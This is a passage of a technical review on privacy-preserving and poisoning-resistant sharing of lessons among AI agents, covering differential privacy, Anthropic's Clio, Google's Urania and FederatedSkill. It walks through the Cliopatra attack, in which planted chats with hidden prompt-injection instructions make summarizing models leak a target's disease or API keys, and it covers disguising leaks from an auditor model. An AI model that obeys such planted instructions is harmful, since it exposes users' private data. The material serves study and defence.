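|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Limit of 3 on update size | 7% | about 90% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 | 10% | 62–69% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |

The ε values for the two kinds of noise are not comparable, because the local version protected single images and the central version protected whole participants. Against this attack, a plain size limit worked about as well as noise at ε = 3, with almost no loss of accuracy. But it gave no privacy, and Lycklama and colleagues later found that it can miss backdoors on rare inputs.

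The e^(kε) limit can't explain these results. At ε = 3, the limit for a single attacker is already a factor of 20. In another test, 10 of 100 participants were attackers, which raises the limit to a factor of about 10 trillion, yet central noise cut the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%. Clipping probably explains part of this drop, since the server shrinks oversized updates before it adds noise.

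The figures for local noise apply only when the attacker adds noise too. When Naseri and colleagues let attackers skip the noise, the backdoor worked better than it did with no defense.

### Why local noise gives attackers more weight

In randomized response, the vendor multiplies the surplus of yeses by 4.1 because the noise hides most of each company's signal. An attacker can send "yes" every time. Switching one message from no to yes raises the estimate by 4.1 companies, so three attackers can add about twelve, as many as really had the problem. With central noise, three false yeses add three companies to the estimate.

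| | Central noise | Local noise |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the true answers? | The operator | Only the contributor |
| Typical error in a count of 30 companies | 2.8 | 11 |
| Added by one false yes | 1 | 4.1 |
| Added by three false yeses | 3 | 12 |

*All figures are for ε = 0.5.*

Cheu and colleagues proved that randomized response shares this weakness with every local method in which contributors send their messages without going back and forth with the operator. A private message must look almost the same whatever the contributor's data are, so large differences in the data produce only small differences in the messages. The operator has to magnify those small differences, including any that an attacker chooses to create.

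The problem grows with the number of possible answers. If each contributor names one item from a list of d items, m attackers among n contributors can distort the overall result by about m√d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. Attackers who lied about their data but followed the protocol could distort it by m/n. The method stops producing useful results once attackers make up roughly ε/√d of contributors. For a list of 10,000 lessons at ε = 0.5, that is 0.5% of contributors, or less than one company in a pool of 30.

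Cheu and colleagues suggest two remedies. Devices could prove they are running the correct noise program, or participants could use cryptography to compute a total with central noise while keeping their inputs hidden.

### Noise and the search for outliers

Local noise also interferes with rules such as Krum, which look for updates that differ from the rest. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, traced the conflict to the size of modern models. A participant adds noise to every number in its update. If the longest permitted update has length 1, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of

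s = 2√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε),

where b is the number of training examples behind the update. With b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s is 0.19. That looks modest, but over the 273,000 numbers of the image classifier from the previous section, the noise adds up to a length of s√d, or about 101.

With this noise added, two participants with identical updates of length 1 would send messages about 143 apart. A malicious update of length 50 would not stand out among them. Averaging cancels part of the noise, but Krum evaluates each update separately, before that happens.

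Guerraoui and colleagues could guarantee resistance only if the attackers' share was at most on the order of b/(√d + b). If the omitted constant is 1, the limit is 16% for the small classifier and 1% for a model with 100 million parameters. They concluded that the usual methods for protecting privacy and for resisting malicious participants were incompatible in large models.

That conclusion turned out to be too strong. The criterion for resistance in the 2021 proof was stricter than necessary, as Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, explain. Four of the five original researchers were among the coauthors of the new analysis. It shows that if participants protect each record from the server, the training error is at least of the order

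d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²,

again without logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of participants, f the number of attackers, m the number of records each participant holds, and G measures how much honest participants' data differ.

The first term, d/(ε²nm²), is the error added by privacy alone. The last term, (f/n) · G², is the error added by resisting attackers alone, and no privacy setting removes it, because a server can't always tell an unusual hospital from a malicious one. The middle term is the extra error from wanting both. It is f/d times the privacy term, so with 10 attackers and 273,000 parameters it hardly matters. Allouah and colleagues designed a filtering rule that achieves this bound. For older rules, such as taking the median, the known guarantees are worse by a factor of d.

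The conflict between privacy and resistance to poisoning arises because the server is not supposed to see the data. Allouah and colleagues cite proofs that the two strengthen each other when contributors trust the server and only outsiders are a threat.

### Getting close to central noise with less trust

Contributors who don't trust the server can get close to the accuracy of centrally added noise if they trust each other in pairs. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) describes a scheme in which every two participants share a secret seed and use it to generate noise that cancels out in the total, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each participant also adds a smaller amount of independent noise, which stays in the total and protects the result.

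The server receives every noisy message separately, so it can filter them. It finds the direction in which the messages vary most, gives less weight to those farthest out in that direction, and repeats. It keeps the average from the round with the least spread. Malicious participants may give their seeds to the server. As long as few participants are malicious, the accuracy approaches that of central noise. If everyone gives the server their seeds, the protection drops to the level that local noise provides.

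The tests used small images of digits and clothing, and the filter would be hard to run on a larger model. Xiang and colleagues say it takes on the order of f(nd² + d³) operations. For the classifier with 273,000 parameters, d³ alone is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

Xiang and colleagues returned to using a trusted server and protected each participant's entire contribution. Their server first blends each update with the noisy result of the previous round, which reduces any one participant's influence and therefore the noise required. Then, for every number in the update, it discards the f highest and f lowest values, averages the rest and adds noise.

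For strongly convex problems, a mathematically simple class that excludes neural networks, they proved that this is close to the best possible. With f attackers among n participants, the error due to privacy grows by a factor of the order 1 + f/n, or about 1.25 for the 250 attackers among 1,000 participants in their experiments. The corresponding factor in the guarantee for the shared-seed scheme is about 1 + f, or 251. Their method was also more accurate than the shared-seed scheme in tests with privacy protection, but its participants have to trust the server with their updates.

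*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) replaces the unrealistically strong mathematical conditions that earlier proofs placed on the training problem with weaker ones.

### Lessons that only one customer has learned

The definition of differential privacy applies unchanged to sentences, even though they have no averages or trimmed values. The set S can be "all versions of the pool that contain the semicolon lesson". If the wholesaler is the only company that has had the problem, the lesson is at most e^ε times as likely to be released when the wholesaler's data is included as when it is left out.

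Without those sessions, the lesson could appear only if a model came up with it by chance. If that chance is 1%, the wholesaler's data can raise it to 1.6% at ε = 0.5, or to 7.4% at ε = 2. To release the lesson 90% of the time, the vendor would need an ε of at least ln(90), or 4.5. For advice that a model would produce once in a million attempts, the same release rate would require an ε of at least 13.7. Allowing a δ of 0.00001 adds at most 0.001 percentage points to the chance.

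A procedure that reliably keeps out a lesson planted by one company also keeps out a true lesson that only one company has discovered. In the example with a threshold of 10, a true lesson with a single supporter gets through 0.56% of the time.

Yang and colleagues propose a support threshold that avoids this loss by letting a contributor share a pattern once enough of its own sessions show it. The wholesaler could then share the semicolon lesson after, say, five broken exports. The threshold gives no differential privacy. It also gives little protection against poisoning, because the contributor counts its own sessions and an attacker can stage five as easily as one.

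### Writing lessons under differential privacy

The vendor also needs a list of candidate lessons to count. If it takes that list from what companies submit, the list itself discloses private data. The vendor could instead produce the wording with private text generation. Lin and colleagues review several such methods that researchers built for writing prompts, and a vendor could adapt them to lessons.

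In DP-OPT, a language model inside the trusted area writes prompts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token through a noisy selection that draws on many subsets of the private examples. A second noisy selection picks the best finished prompt, and only that prompt goes to the outside model. If each company's sessions formed one subset, the procedure could protect whole companies. "Semicolon" would then enter the lesson only if the sessions of many companies supported it.

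Thirty companies are too few for this. Suppose the vendor spends ε = 0.1 on each word of a 25-word lesson, for a total of 2.5 by simple addition. The Laplace noise in each word's vote count then has a standard deviation of 14 votes, when only 30 companies are voting. With 3,000 companies, the same noise would hardly matter.

In DP-ES, a model that never sees private data writes the candidates, and private records are used only to score them, with noise added to the scores. The privacy loss depends on the number of scores rather than the number of words. Lin and colleagues report that DP-ES clearly beat DP-OPT on mathematical and medical questions and performed about the same on banking queries and general instructions, although the privacy levels were not exactly matched.

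If each of the 30 companies scored a candidate lesson from 0 to 1, the average at ε = 0.5 would typically be off by 0.09, which is accurate enough to separate a good lesson from a useless one. But scoring ten candidates would bring the total privacy loss to ε = 5. An attacker controlling one company could move an average by at most 1/30, if the vendor enforced the range. This approach is limited because the private sessions can only be used to choose among ideas the model already had.

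Either method yields readable text that an inspector can test. If the vendor is the trusted party, it can also keep the sessions and check lessons against them, because noise added centrally protects companies from one another and from outsiders, but not from the vendor. The vendor can't publish which companies a lesson came from without breaking the privacy guarantee. If an inspector withdraws a lesson because of something in a session, the withdrawal is another output that depends on private data, so a strict accounting of privacy loss would have to include it.

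### Use in agent memory by late 2026

Yang and colleagues searched the literature up to September 29, 2026, and found no formal privacy mechanism in the systems whose agents exchange text or rules. Two of the five systems instead tested their uploads for leaks. Lin and colleagues, who searched up to November 10, found something similar in two systems that share skills, FedSkillGit and FederatedSkill, which both rely on filters that look for private content.

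*P-FedSkill* (November 2026) groups each participant's sessions by type of task and turns them into skills, leaving out steps specific to one session. This makes the skills more general and probably less revealing, but does not by itself guarantee differential privacy for any ε.

The finding does not extend to agent memory as a whole. *DP-MemView* (2026) applies differential privacy when other applications draw on one user's memory. In its example, a meal-planning application could infer from a long series of recommendations that a user has a blood-sugar problem. The system gives the application one of several prepared views of the memory, chosen with some randomness, and counts each choice against a privacy budget for the attributes involved. When the budget runs out, the application gets a generic view. This protects facts about one person and doesn't pool lessons from many.

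One likely reason for the gap is that agents depend on exact details. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts a particularly sharp trade-off between privacy and usefulness for agents because success at a task depends on precise context. Noise may turn advice about semicolons in customer names into advice to check the data before exporting, which is safe to share but of little help to the next clerk. Summaries of general trends can tolerate that loss more easily, and Urania, which summarizes chatbot conversations, applies differential privacy to text from many users.

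## Anthropic Insights: summaries of private chats and an attack that exposed them

Few companies protect summaries of private chats with differential privacy. Systems at Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google instead use models or filters to remove private details, and publish only results about groups of users. The best documented of these is Anthropic Insights, which Anthropic called Clio until August 2026. It describes what people use Anthropic's model Claude for. The system sanitizes each session, merges it with similar ones, and releases the result to people who are not allowed to read the sessions. A lesson pool would have to do the same, though it would produce lessons for agents rather than descriptions of use.

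### How a chat becomes part of a summary

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. Suppose the clerk at the furniture wholesaler had asked Claude about the broken invoice export. A small model reads the chat and answers a question about it, such as what the user wants overall. It is instructed to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. The answer might be that the user asked for help with an invoice export that stops partway. The later steps use this description instead of the chat.

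Another model turns the description into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups descriptions with similar lists into clusters. The system then drops every cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic keeps the number of clusters secret because people who run many fake accounts could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a random sample of 50 descriptions, plus 50 from just outside the cluster for contrast. It then writes a title and a two-sentence summary, and is again instructed to omit private details. Finally, a model acting as an auditor rates the summary from 1 (could identify one person or a small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A rating of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The system removes anything rated below 3.

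The rules protect organizations as well as people. A summary that would identify a business with 15 employees counts as private, so the wholesaler would have some protection. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the process on 100,000 conversations would cost $49.

### What a minimum cluster size protects

The minimum size resembles an older rule called k-anonymity, which allows a publisher to release a record only if at least k people share the same identifying details. Someone who knows that a neighbor is in a group of 50 still can't tell which record is the neighbor's. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Clio's protection as loosely based on this idea. The exact protection is hard to state because it also depends on how well the models follow their instructions.

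A minimum cluster size does not protect a secret that everyone in the cluster shares. If all 50 accounts in a cluster asked about closing the same factory, anyone who knows that a certain manager is among them learns that the manager asked about it. Readers can also recover a small group by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a fact about an identifiable person or group.

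The rule also assumes that 50 accounts belong to 50 different people, which matters for the attack described below.

### Anthropic's own privacy measurements

Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor model rate material from a sample of 5,000 conversations at three stages. About 10% of the original conversations and about 1.5% of the short descriptions got a 1 or 2, meaning they contained private information. Almost all the cluster summaries got a 5, and the few others got a 4.

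These figures depend on the auditor's accuracy. To test it, Tamkin and colleagues took 607 harmless summaries and made 630 others unsafe by adding invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. The auditor classified 98% of them correctly. This is good evidence that it detects such details, but weaker evidence that it detects identifying combinations of ordinary facts. The auditor's score also reflects whether a text identifies someone, not how sensitive the text is. One example in its instructions, a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts, gets a 5 because it could describe many people.

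People had to read chats to check whether the summaries were accurate. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their descriptions and found 96% accurate. In a larger check of clusters, about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their assigned clusters.

### An attack with planted chats

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of the system and attacked it. Their attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and knows which models the system uses and the minimum cluster size. The attacker can also chat with the chatbot and read the published summaries.

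The attacker plants chats that resemble the target's, one fewer than the minimum cluster size (49 in the experiments, where the minimum was 50). If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches the minimum and the system publishes a summary of it. If no other chat joins, the system drops the cluster. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models can follow commands that appear in the text they are processing. Some instructions get the planted text past the first model intact, and others make the summarizing model include any medical history it finds. The planted chats contain no medical history, so a disease in the summary probably comes from the target's chat.

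Annamalai and colleagues used a model to write 100 medical chats, each mentioning a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They ran the system once for each chat, on a mix of that chat, the planted chats and 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public collection. They repeated the experiment with models from four families. A model given only the known facts, and no summary, guessed the disease correctly for 22% of the targets.

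| | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's chat joined the planted chats | 89% | 46% | 52% | 43% |
| Attacker found the disease by word search | 71% | 37% | 37% | 34% |
| Attacker found the disease with a model's help | 81% | 44% | 42% | 39% |
| Attacker who may abstain gave an answer | 65% | 19% | 20% | 17% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

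*The attacker knew one symptom. Guessing without the summaries succeeded for 22% of targets.*

The success rates in the second and third rows include some lucky guesses, because an attacker who found nothing in the summaries guessed. The attacker who may abstain answers only if a summary matches the target and names a disease. With Claude models, this attacker answered for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Guessing would have been right for 4 of those 17.

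The attack depends on a failure in the first step, which the attacker does not control. The model that writes the short descriptions is supposed to remove private details, but the disease remained in 39% to 73% of the descriptions, depending on the model family, and in 49% with Claude. The instructions list names, locations and contact details as examples of what to omit, but not diseases.

The attack became much less effective as the number of real chats grew. In these tests, the attacker knew five symptoms. With Claude models, an attacker allowed to abstain answered for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Those answers were still always right, compared with 53% for guessing. The answer rate falls because a larger collection has more clusters where the target's chat can end up. The 2% figure is a rough estimate because it represents only two of 100 targets.

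Several features of the experiment favored the attacker. The synthetic chats had to include the patient's age and medical history, which real patients often leave out. The attacker's list of diseases always included the correct one. The local copy required only a minimum number of chats, while the real system also requires a minimum number of accounts.

In a smaller test, Annamalai and colleagues also planted chats to extract API keys, the passwords that programs use to access online services. They recovered the key from 56 of 100 requests to build an app, although the requests included an instruction to keep the key unchanged, which made recovery easier. Agents' sessions can also contain such keys, since agents log in to databases and other services.

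### Why the auditor missed the leaks

The first experiments left out the auditor, so Annamalai and colleagues tested it separately. Across the four model families, the attacker could confidently read the target's disease from 163 summaries. The auditor flagged none of these, whether it came from the same family as the other models or was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger than most of those models. It gave more than half of the summaries a 5, the best rating.

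The auditor's explanations cited the lack of names and places in the summaries and the fact that many people share an age, a gender or a symptom. A summary about a 47-year-old man with swollen lymph nodes and a history of lung cancer does fit many men. But the attacker has a particular man in mind, already knows his age and symptom, and needs only the rest. An auditor given only one summary can't account for what its readers already know.

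A human reviewer might have noticed something odd about these summaries, so Annamalai and colleagues built a second version of the attack, in which the summary looks like an unrelated, harmless request but still names the disease. With Claude models, this attacker could give an answer for 25% of targets, compared with 26% in the undisguised version. With Gemma, the share fell from 37% to 13%. At most 15% of the disguised summaries mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, while all the undisguised ones did.

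### When weak inspection becomes a privacy failure

In federated learning, poisoning damages the shared model and privacy makes that harder to stop, whereas here the planted chats exposed someone's secret. The minimum of 50 is supposed to hide the target among 49 other people, but it fails to if one attacker wrote the other 49 chats. Secure aggregation fails in the same way when a server invents all the other participants. A privacy rule that counts contributors therefore works only if someone checks that they are real.

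The accounting vendor could face the same attack. Suppose it publishes a lesson only after ten similar sessions, and a competitor of the wholesaler has a login at one of the other companies. The competitor could stage nine sessions about invoice exports at a furniture business, with hidden instructions to include any details about suppliers. If the wholesaler's session were grouped with these, the lesson might reveal which supplier the wholesaler plans to drop. Requiring sessions from ten different companies would make this much harder, because the competitor would need access to nine of them. A public chatbot has less protection, since almost anyone can open an account.

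Planted chats must be similar enough to land in one cluster, which could help an inspector spot them. An attacker can still vary their wording to get past a filter for exact copies, as Annamalai and colleagues did. Dozens of similar chats from a few new accounts would look suspicious to someone who could see both the chats and the accounts, but analysts who use the research version of Anthropic Insights can't see either.

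### Anthropic's reply and the 2026 audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and commented on how feasible such an attack would be. It said it was exploring tighter limits on access and better filters for the descriptions and summaries. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that this will be enough without a formal guarantee, because filters miss things and attackers can disguise the results further.

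Anthropic (2026) reported in August on a pilot that opened the system to outsiders. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran the studies, and its staff read every cluster title and summary before releasing the results to the researchers and later to the public. The studies excluded conversations from users on business plans and from customers who connect their own software to Claude.

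The pilot also showed how privacy makes mistakes harder to find. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read them to check. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, whose chats they could read, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude users' conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had distorted them.

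The appendix warns against questions that assume a problem. If a researcher asks Claude for a criticism of every conversation, it will produce one even when nothing went wrong. The same could happen in a lesson pool if the vendor asks a model what the agent should have done differently in each session.

Anthropic also gave the clusters from the pilot to privacy researchers at Imperial College London. They had two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits, and a document describing the attacks Anthropic thought the system should withstand. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases typical of that project. Anthropic did not consider this a violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

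A higher minimum would also make attacks that use planted chats harder. If the summarizing model still read only 50 descriptions per cluster, a minimum of 500 would force the attacker to plant 499 chats, and the model would read the target's description only one time in ten. However, more of the uncommon topics would disappear from the results.

The audit tested what a reader could learn from finished summaries, not what an attacker could achieve by planting chats beforehand. Anthropic's document calls such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. The attacker would not know a study's question or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be picked in random sampling, form a cluster and get past reviewers. Sampling alone is a serious obstacle. If a study used one conversation in a hundred, the attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample,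 and the target's chat would have only a 1% chance of being in it.

Annamalai and colleagues object that people with access to a study could get around some of these obstacles. A researcher who helps design a study knows its question, may guess its dates, and could plant chats or tell someone else what to plant. Anthropic's document covers an outsider who plants chats and a dishonest researcher who manipulates the study's design, but not a researcher who plants chats. Annamalai and colleagues also cite one of Anthropic's own reports as evidence that malicious actors already have very large numbers of conversations with Claude.

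The objection is a fair criticism of the audit, which cannot rule out an attack it did not cover. But nobody has tested the attack on the real system, so the objection does not show that it would work there. Even a researcher who knew everything about a study could not ensure that a particular person's chat was in the sample. An attacker trying to expose any one of several hundred people would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues targeted only one chat at a time.

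### Urania: noise in place of judgment

Urania, from Liu and colleagues at Google, follows Clio's general plan but does not rely on models to leave out private details. (Kairouz co-wrote both *Urania* and *Cliopatra*.) It adds noise to the centers of the clusters, so that no single chat can noticeably move them, and to the count used to decide whether a cluster is large enough. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts, and gives the summarizing model only the most frequent keywords, never the chats or their descriptions.

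This design keeps planted instructions away from the summarizing model. A planted chat can contribute at most five keywords from the list, whatever it contains. The whole procedure is differentially private.

The loss of detail is large. Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified Clio on a public collection of chats and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's summaries.

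| Total ε | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 17 | 72% |
| No noise | 91% |

At ε = 17, the setting that keeps most topics, one chat could in theory multiply the chance of an outcome by 24 million, so the privacy guarantee is very weak. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to about 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the noisy clustering, which places many cluster centers far from any actual chat.

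The summaries also become vaguer. A chat about how to extract the last character of a file was given a title about software development, version control and educational resources. Another, about whether the assistant spoke Russian, was placed under AI-powered applications and open-source technology, probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A lesson about semicolons in customer names would probably be reduced to something like "invoices and data export". A model comparing the two systems chose Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time, but it rated both systems below 1.4 on average on a scale from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would be more bothered by the missing detail.

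Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified Urania with every disease on the keyword list and no minimum cluster size. At ε = 25, the attacker's answers were right 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the model family, compared with 100% against Clio. Noise often put an unrelated disease into the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust it. At ε = 50, the answers were right 58% to 100% of the time. Both settings are much looser than the ones Liu and colleagues used, and at ε = 25 the mathematical guarantee is close to meaningless, but the noise still helped in practice. Urania's guarantee applies to single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who discusses an illness in twenty chats.

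Google has used Urania on real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana model to create or edit images, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). *SHIP* (2026) compares a new differentially private method for the same task with several existing ones, including Urania.

OpenAI has a simpler way to limit what a summary can reveal. Models sort each chat into categories from fixed lists, so the results can't include a sentence about someone's illness, and OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker could still use fake accounts to reach the 100-user minimum and expose a rare category, but they have not tested this. Fixed categories would be of limited use for a lesson pool, because they could be used to count known problems but not to describe a new solution.

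### A separate version for safety staff

Anthropic also uses the system to look for misuse, with several of the protections removed. Anthropic's customer help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this a different version of Clio.

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cluster size | Yes | No |
| Model audits the summaries | Yes | No |
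| Results lead back to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and outsiders if Anthropic publishes them | A few authorized staff |

The safety version can reveal patterns that no single chat shows. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. None of the individual conversations broke the rules, but the accounts were clearly working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt to produce sexually explicit role-play. Staff review suspicious clusters and accounts before taking action, because the clusters can include innocent users.

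Planted medical chats would form a similar pattern, so the safety version could probably help find them. That would protect the target only if staff looked for such groups and removed them before the research version produced its summaries. A few staff members could then make the summaries safer for everyone else to read.

The split suggests that Anthropic could not get both privacy and inspection from one set of results. A minimum cluster size hides small groups of attackers as well as small groups of patients, and an analyst who can't trace a summary to an account can't ban the account. Anthropic therefore gives different people different views of the same conversations. Outside researchers and most employees get summaries, while users' privacy from the safety staff depends on access rules and on the staff following them.

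This arrangement also requires Anthropic to keep the conversations and the link to each account for as long as the staff may need them. Anthropic excludes some organizations that have agreements against storing their data, so it can't use the system to look for misuse in their conversations. The accounting vendor could divide access in the same way, giving all 30 companies a lesson without saying where it came from and letting two or three employees trace it to the original sessions for as long as the vendor keeps them.

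## FederatedSkill: sharing edits to skills while sessions stay with the customer

If the accounting vendor lets a few employees read the sessions behind a lesson, the wholesaler has to trust those employees and the vendor's rules. The wholesaler could instead keep its sessions on its own machines and send the vendor only what its agent has learned. *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. It works like federated learning, but clients exchange edits to skills rather than lists of numbers, so the server can read what it receives.

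### How a session becomes an edit

Each client in FederatedSkill is one customer's agent, with its own language model and skill library. The agent works on a task using its skills, and a checking program scores the result. A model on the client's side then reads the current library, the score, the failed checks and a shortened record of the session, which keeps the first step and the most recent ones and cuts long tool outputs. From these it writes an edit, which lists files to add, replace or delete. It is instructed to leave out values, identifiers and outputs that belong only to this task.

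The client sends the server the edit, the score and a one-sentence summary of the reason for the edit. The session stays with the client. The server also holds a copy of each client's skill library and a record of which model each client uses.

An agent on the server reads the edits from all clients and updates a table of which clients can handle which kinds of task. It then prepares a new library for each client, adopting some edits whole, rewriting others to suit the client's model and rejecting the rest. When Yang and colleagues instead gave all clients the same skill for each kind of task, success rates on five kinds of task were about 10 to 12 points lower.

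One edit in the FederatedSkill experiments corrected a mistake in production planning. The task combined overdue work and the first week's demand in a single figure, 598.24. The demand was 98.24, so the overdue work was 500. An agent that had learned only from its own sessions entered 598.24 as overdue work and then added the demand again. Its skill included a step for checking the total afterwards, but no instructions for splitting the figure.

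An agent in FederatedSkill solved the same task with a rule that came from another client. That client had first written the rule for one particular task and made it more general two rounds later:

| | Rule for the starting amount of overdue work |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | X − Demand[Week 4] |
| After the edit | X − Demand[first_period] |

X is the combined figure. The later task's plan started in week 3, so the original rule would have subtracted the wrong week's demand. As with ShareMem, removing a detail of one client's task also made the lesson more useful to others.

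### What the clients gained

Yang and colleagues tested FederatedSkill with three clients on 20 kinds of office task, such as auditing a distribution center or extracting data from scanned documents. When all three clients used the same model, the average success rate was 45.8%, compared with 37.4% for agents that learned only from their own sessions. When each client used a different model, the gains ranged from 4.8 to 6.6 points. The paper's headline gain of 44.4 points comes from one client on one kind of task, where it solved eight of nine tasks instead of four. Some other results fell by up to 25 points.

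Yao, Rabbani and colleagues tested FederatedSkill against their own competing system in *Federation over Text* (2026). FederatedSkill raised the success rate from 84% to 88% on the tasks that had supplied the lessons, but lowered it from 85% to 76% on new tasks. The shared skills may have fitted the original tasks too closely.

### The privacy audit

To find out what the edits reveal, Yang and colleagues sampled 54 combinations of client, round and kind of task. A model read the full sessions and listed 1,123 sensitive items, leaving out vocabulary that an agent needs for the task, such as "inventory". An item counted as leaked if it appeared word for word in the text being checked, or if two models from different companies agreed that the text revealed it.

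| Text examined | Sensitive items found |
|---|---|
| Naive summary of the session | 52% |
| Public description of the task | 22.5% |
| Edit sent to the server | 5.08% |
| Skill library after the last round | 3.12% |
| Merged edit sent back to clients | 0.09% |
| Edit from an unrelated kind of task | 0.09% |

The naive summary, written by a model that was not told to generalize, leaked at ten times the rate of the edits. This suggests that the instruction to generalize matters more than shortening the text. The 5.08% is about 57 items. None were bank accounts, prices, dates or file names, but 12% of the unexplained constants in the sessions leaked.

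The merged edits contained about one of the 1,123 items, no more than edits from unrelated tasks did. However, the final libraries contained about 35, so small leaks can build up over several rounds. Some of these items may have stayed in the library of the client they came from. The 22.5% for public task descriptions also suggests a problem with the list, since anyone could learn or guess many of its "sensitive" items from the description.

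In a separate test, Yang and colleagues planted six invented secrets in nine sessions about salary planning: two people's names, an employee number, a number in the format of a US Social Security number, an internal email address and a confidential project code. They put each one into the user's request, the agent's reasoning and a tool's output. None appeared in any of the nine resulting edits. This is encouraging for details that a lesson doesn't need, but a secret that explains why a fix works would be harder to leave out.

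They also asked a model to reconstruct the task description from an edit alone, and measured how similar its answer was to the real description. The score was 0.532, compared with 0.357 for an unrelated edit and 0.799 for a naive summary. Yang and colleagues conclude that an edit reveals minimally more than an unrelated one. Their numbers do not support this, because

(0.532 − 0.357) / (0.799 − 0.357) ≈ 0.40,

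so the score lies 40% of the way from the unrelated edit to the naive summary. The similarity scale doesn't measure information directly, so this does not mean that an edit gives away 40% of a task. But it does give a reader a fair idea of what the client was working on.

Yao and colleagues found larger leaks when they attacked several systems on 23 everyday tasks, some involving email. They recovered 26 personal details from raw sessions, 11 from FederatedSkill's edits and none from their own system's lessons. They have an interest in their own system doing well, but their tasks probably contained more personal information than the spreadsheets and planning problems in the original audit.

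How much private information can be removed from a skill also depends on the skill's purpose. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) examines skills that imitate a particular person, written from that person's records. These skills scored 55 to 66 overall on a measure of how much private and identifying information they covered, and the scores were highest for the way the person communicates. Removing those communication traits would defeat the skill's purpose.

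### What the server can check

An edit in FederatedSkill is ordinary text, unlike a masked update in secure aggregation, which looks like random numbers. The vendor could read the edit, run its scripts and try its advice on a test system. The server agent also keeps an audit log that records, for every file it considers, the action, the client that sent the edit, the score and a reason. In one round, it adopted a client's own edit, which had the top score of 1.0. It rejected another client's edit, which scored 0.66, noting that the attempt had failed and that the long text did not suit the receiving model. If a harmful instruction turned up later, the vendor could use the log to find which client had sent it.

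Only the client has the session, so the vendor can't tell whether the edit matches what happened or how the client arrived at its score. In the experiments, the benchmark's checking program calculated every score. Much ordinary work has no such program, so a score might depend on the agent's own opinion.

*Learning by Doing* (2026) describes Zep Agent Skills, a service that records how strong the evidence for an outcome is: none, the agent's own report, or independent verification. A similar label would make FederatedSkill's scores easier to interpret if clients are honest, but a dishonest client could falsify the label as easily as it could report a false score of 1.0.

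The score strongly influences which edits spread. The server agent's instructions treat 1.0 as a pass and anything lower as a failure, and they recommend adopting passing edits in full. A fraudster who controlled one client could attach a perfect score to an edit that skips the bank check for one supplier. Yang and colleagues assume that all clients are trustworthy and leave malicious ones to future work, so their experiments don't show how often the server agent would notice such an edit.

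### What sanitizing does to the evidence

Even an honest lesson is harder to check after sanitizing. Suppose the wholesaler's agent saw no error message and reported that the invoice export had succeeded, but the new file contains only 1,204 of the 1,310 invoices. The two figures show how much business the company does, so the model that writes the edit leaves them out. The lesson still recommends text quoting, but nothing in it shows that 106 invoices are missing.

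| Detail in the session | Why the client would remove it | What it would tell an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1,310 invoices to export, 1,204 in the file | Reveals the volume of business | The fix did not work |
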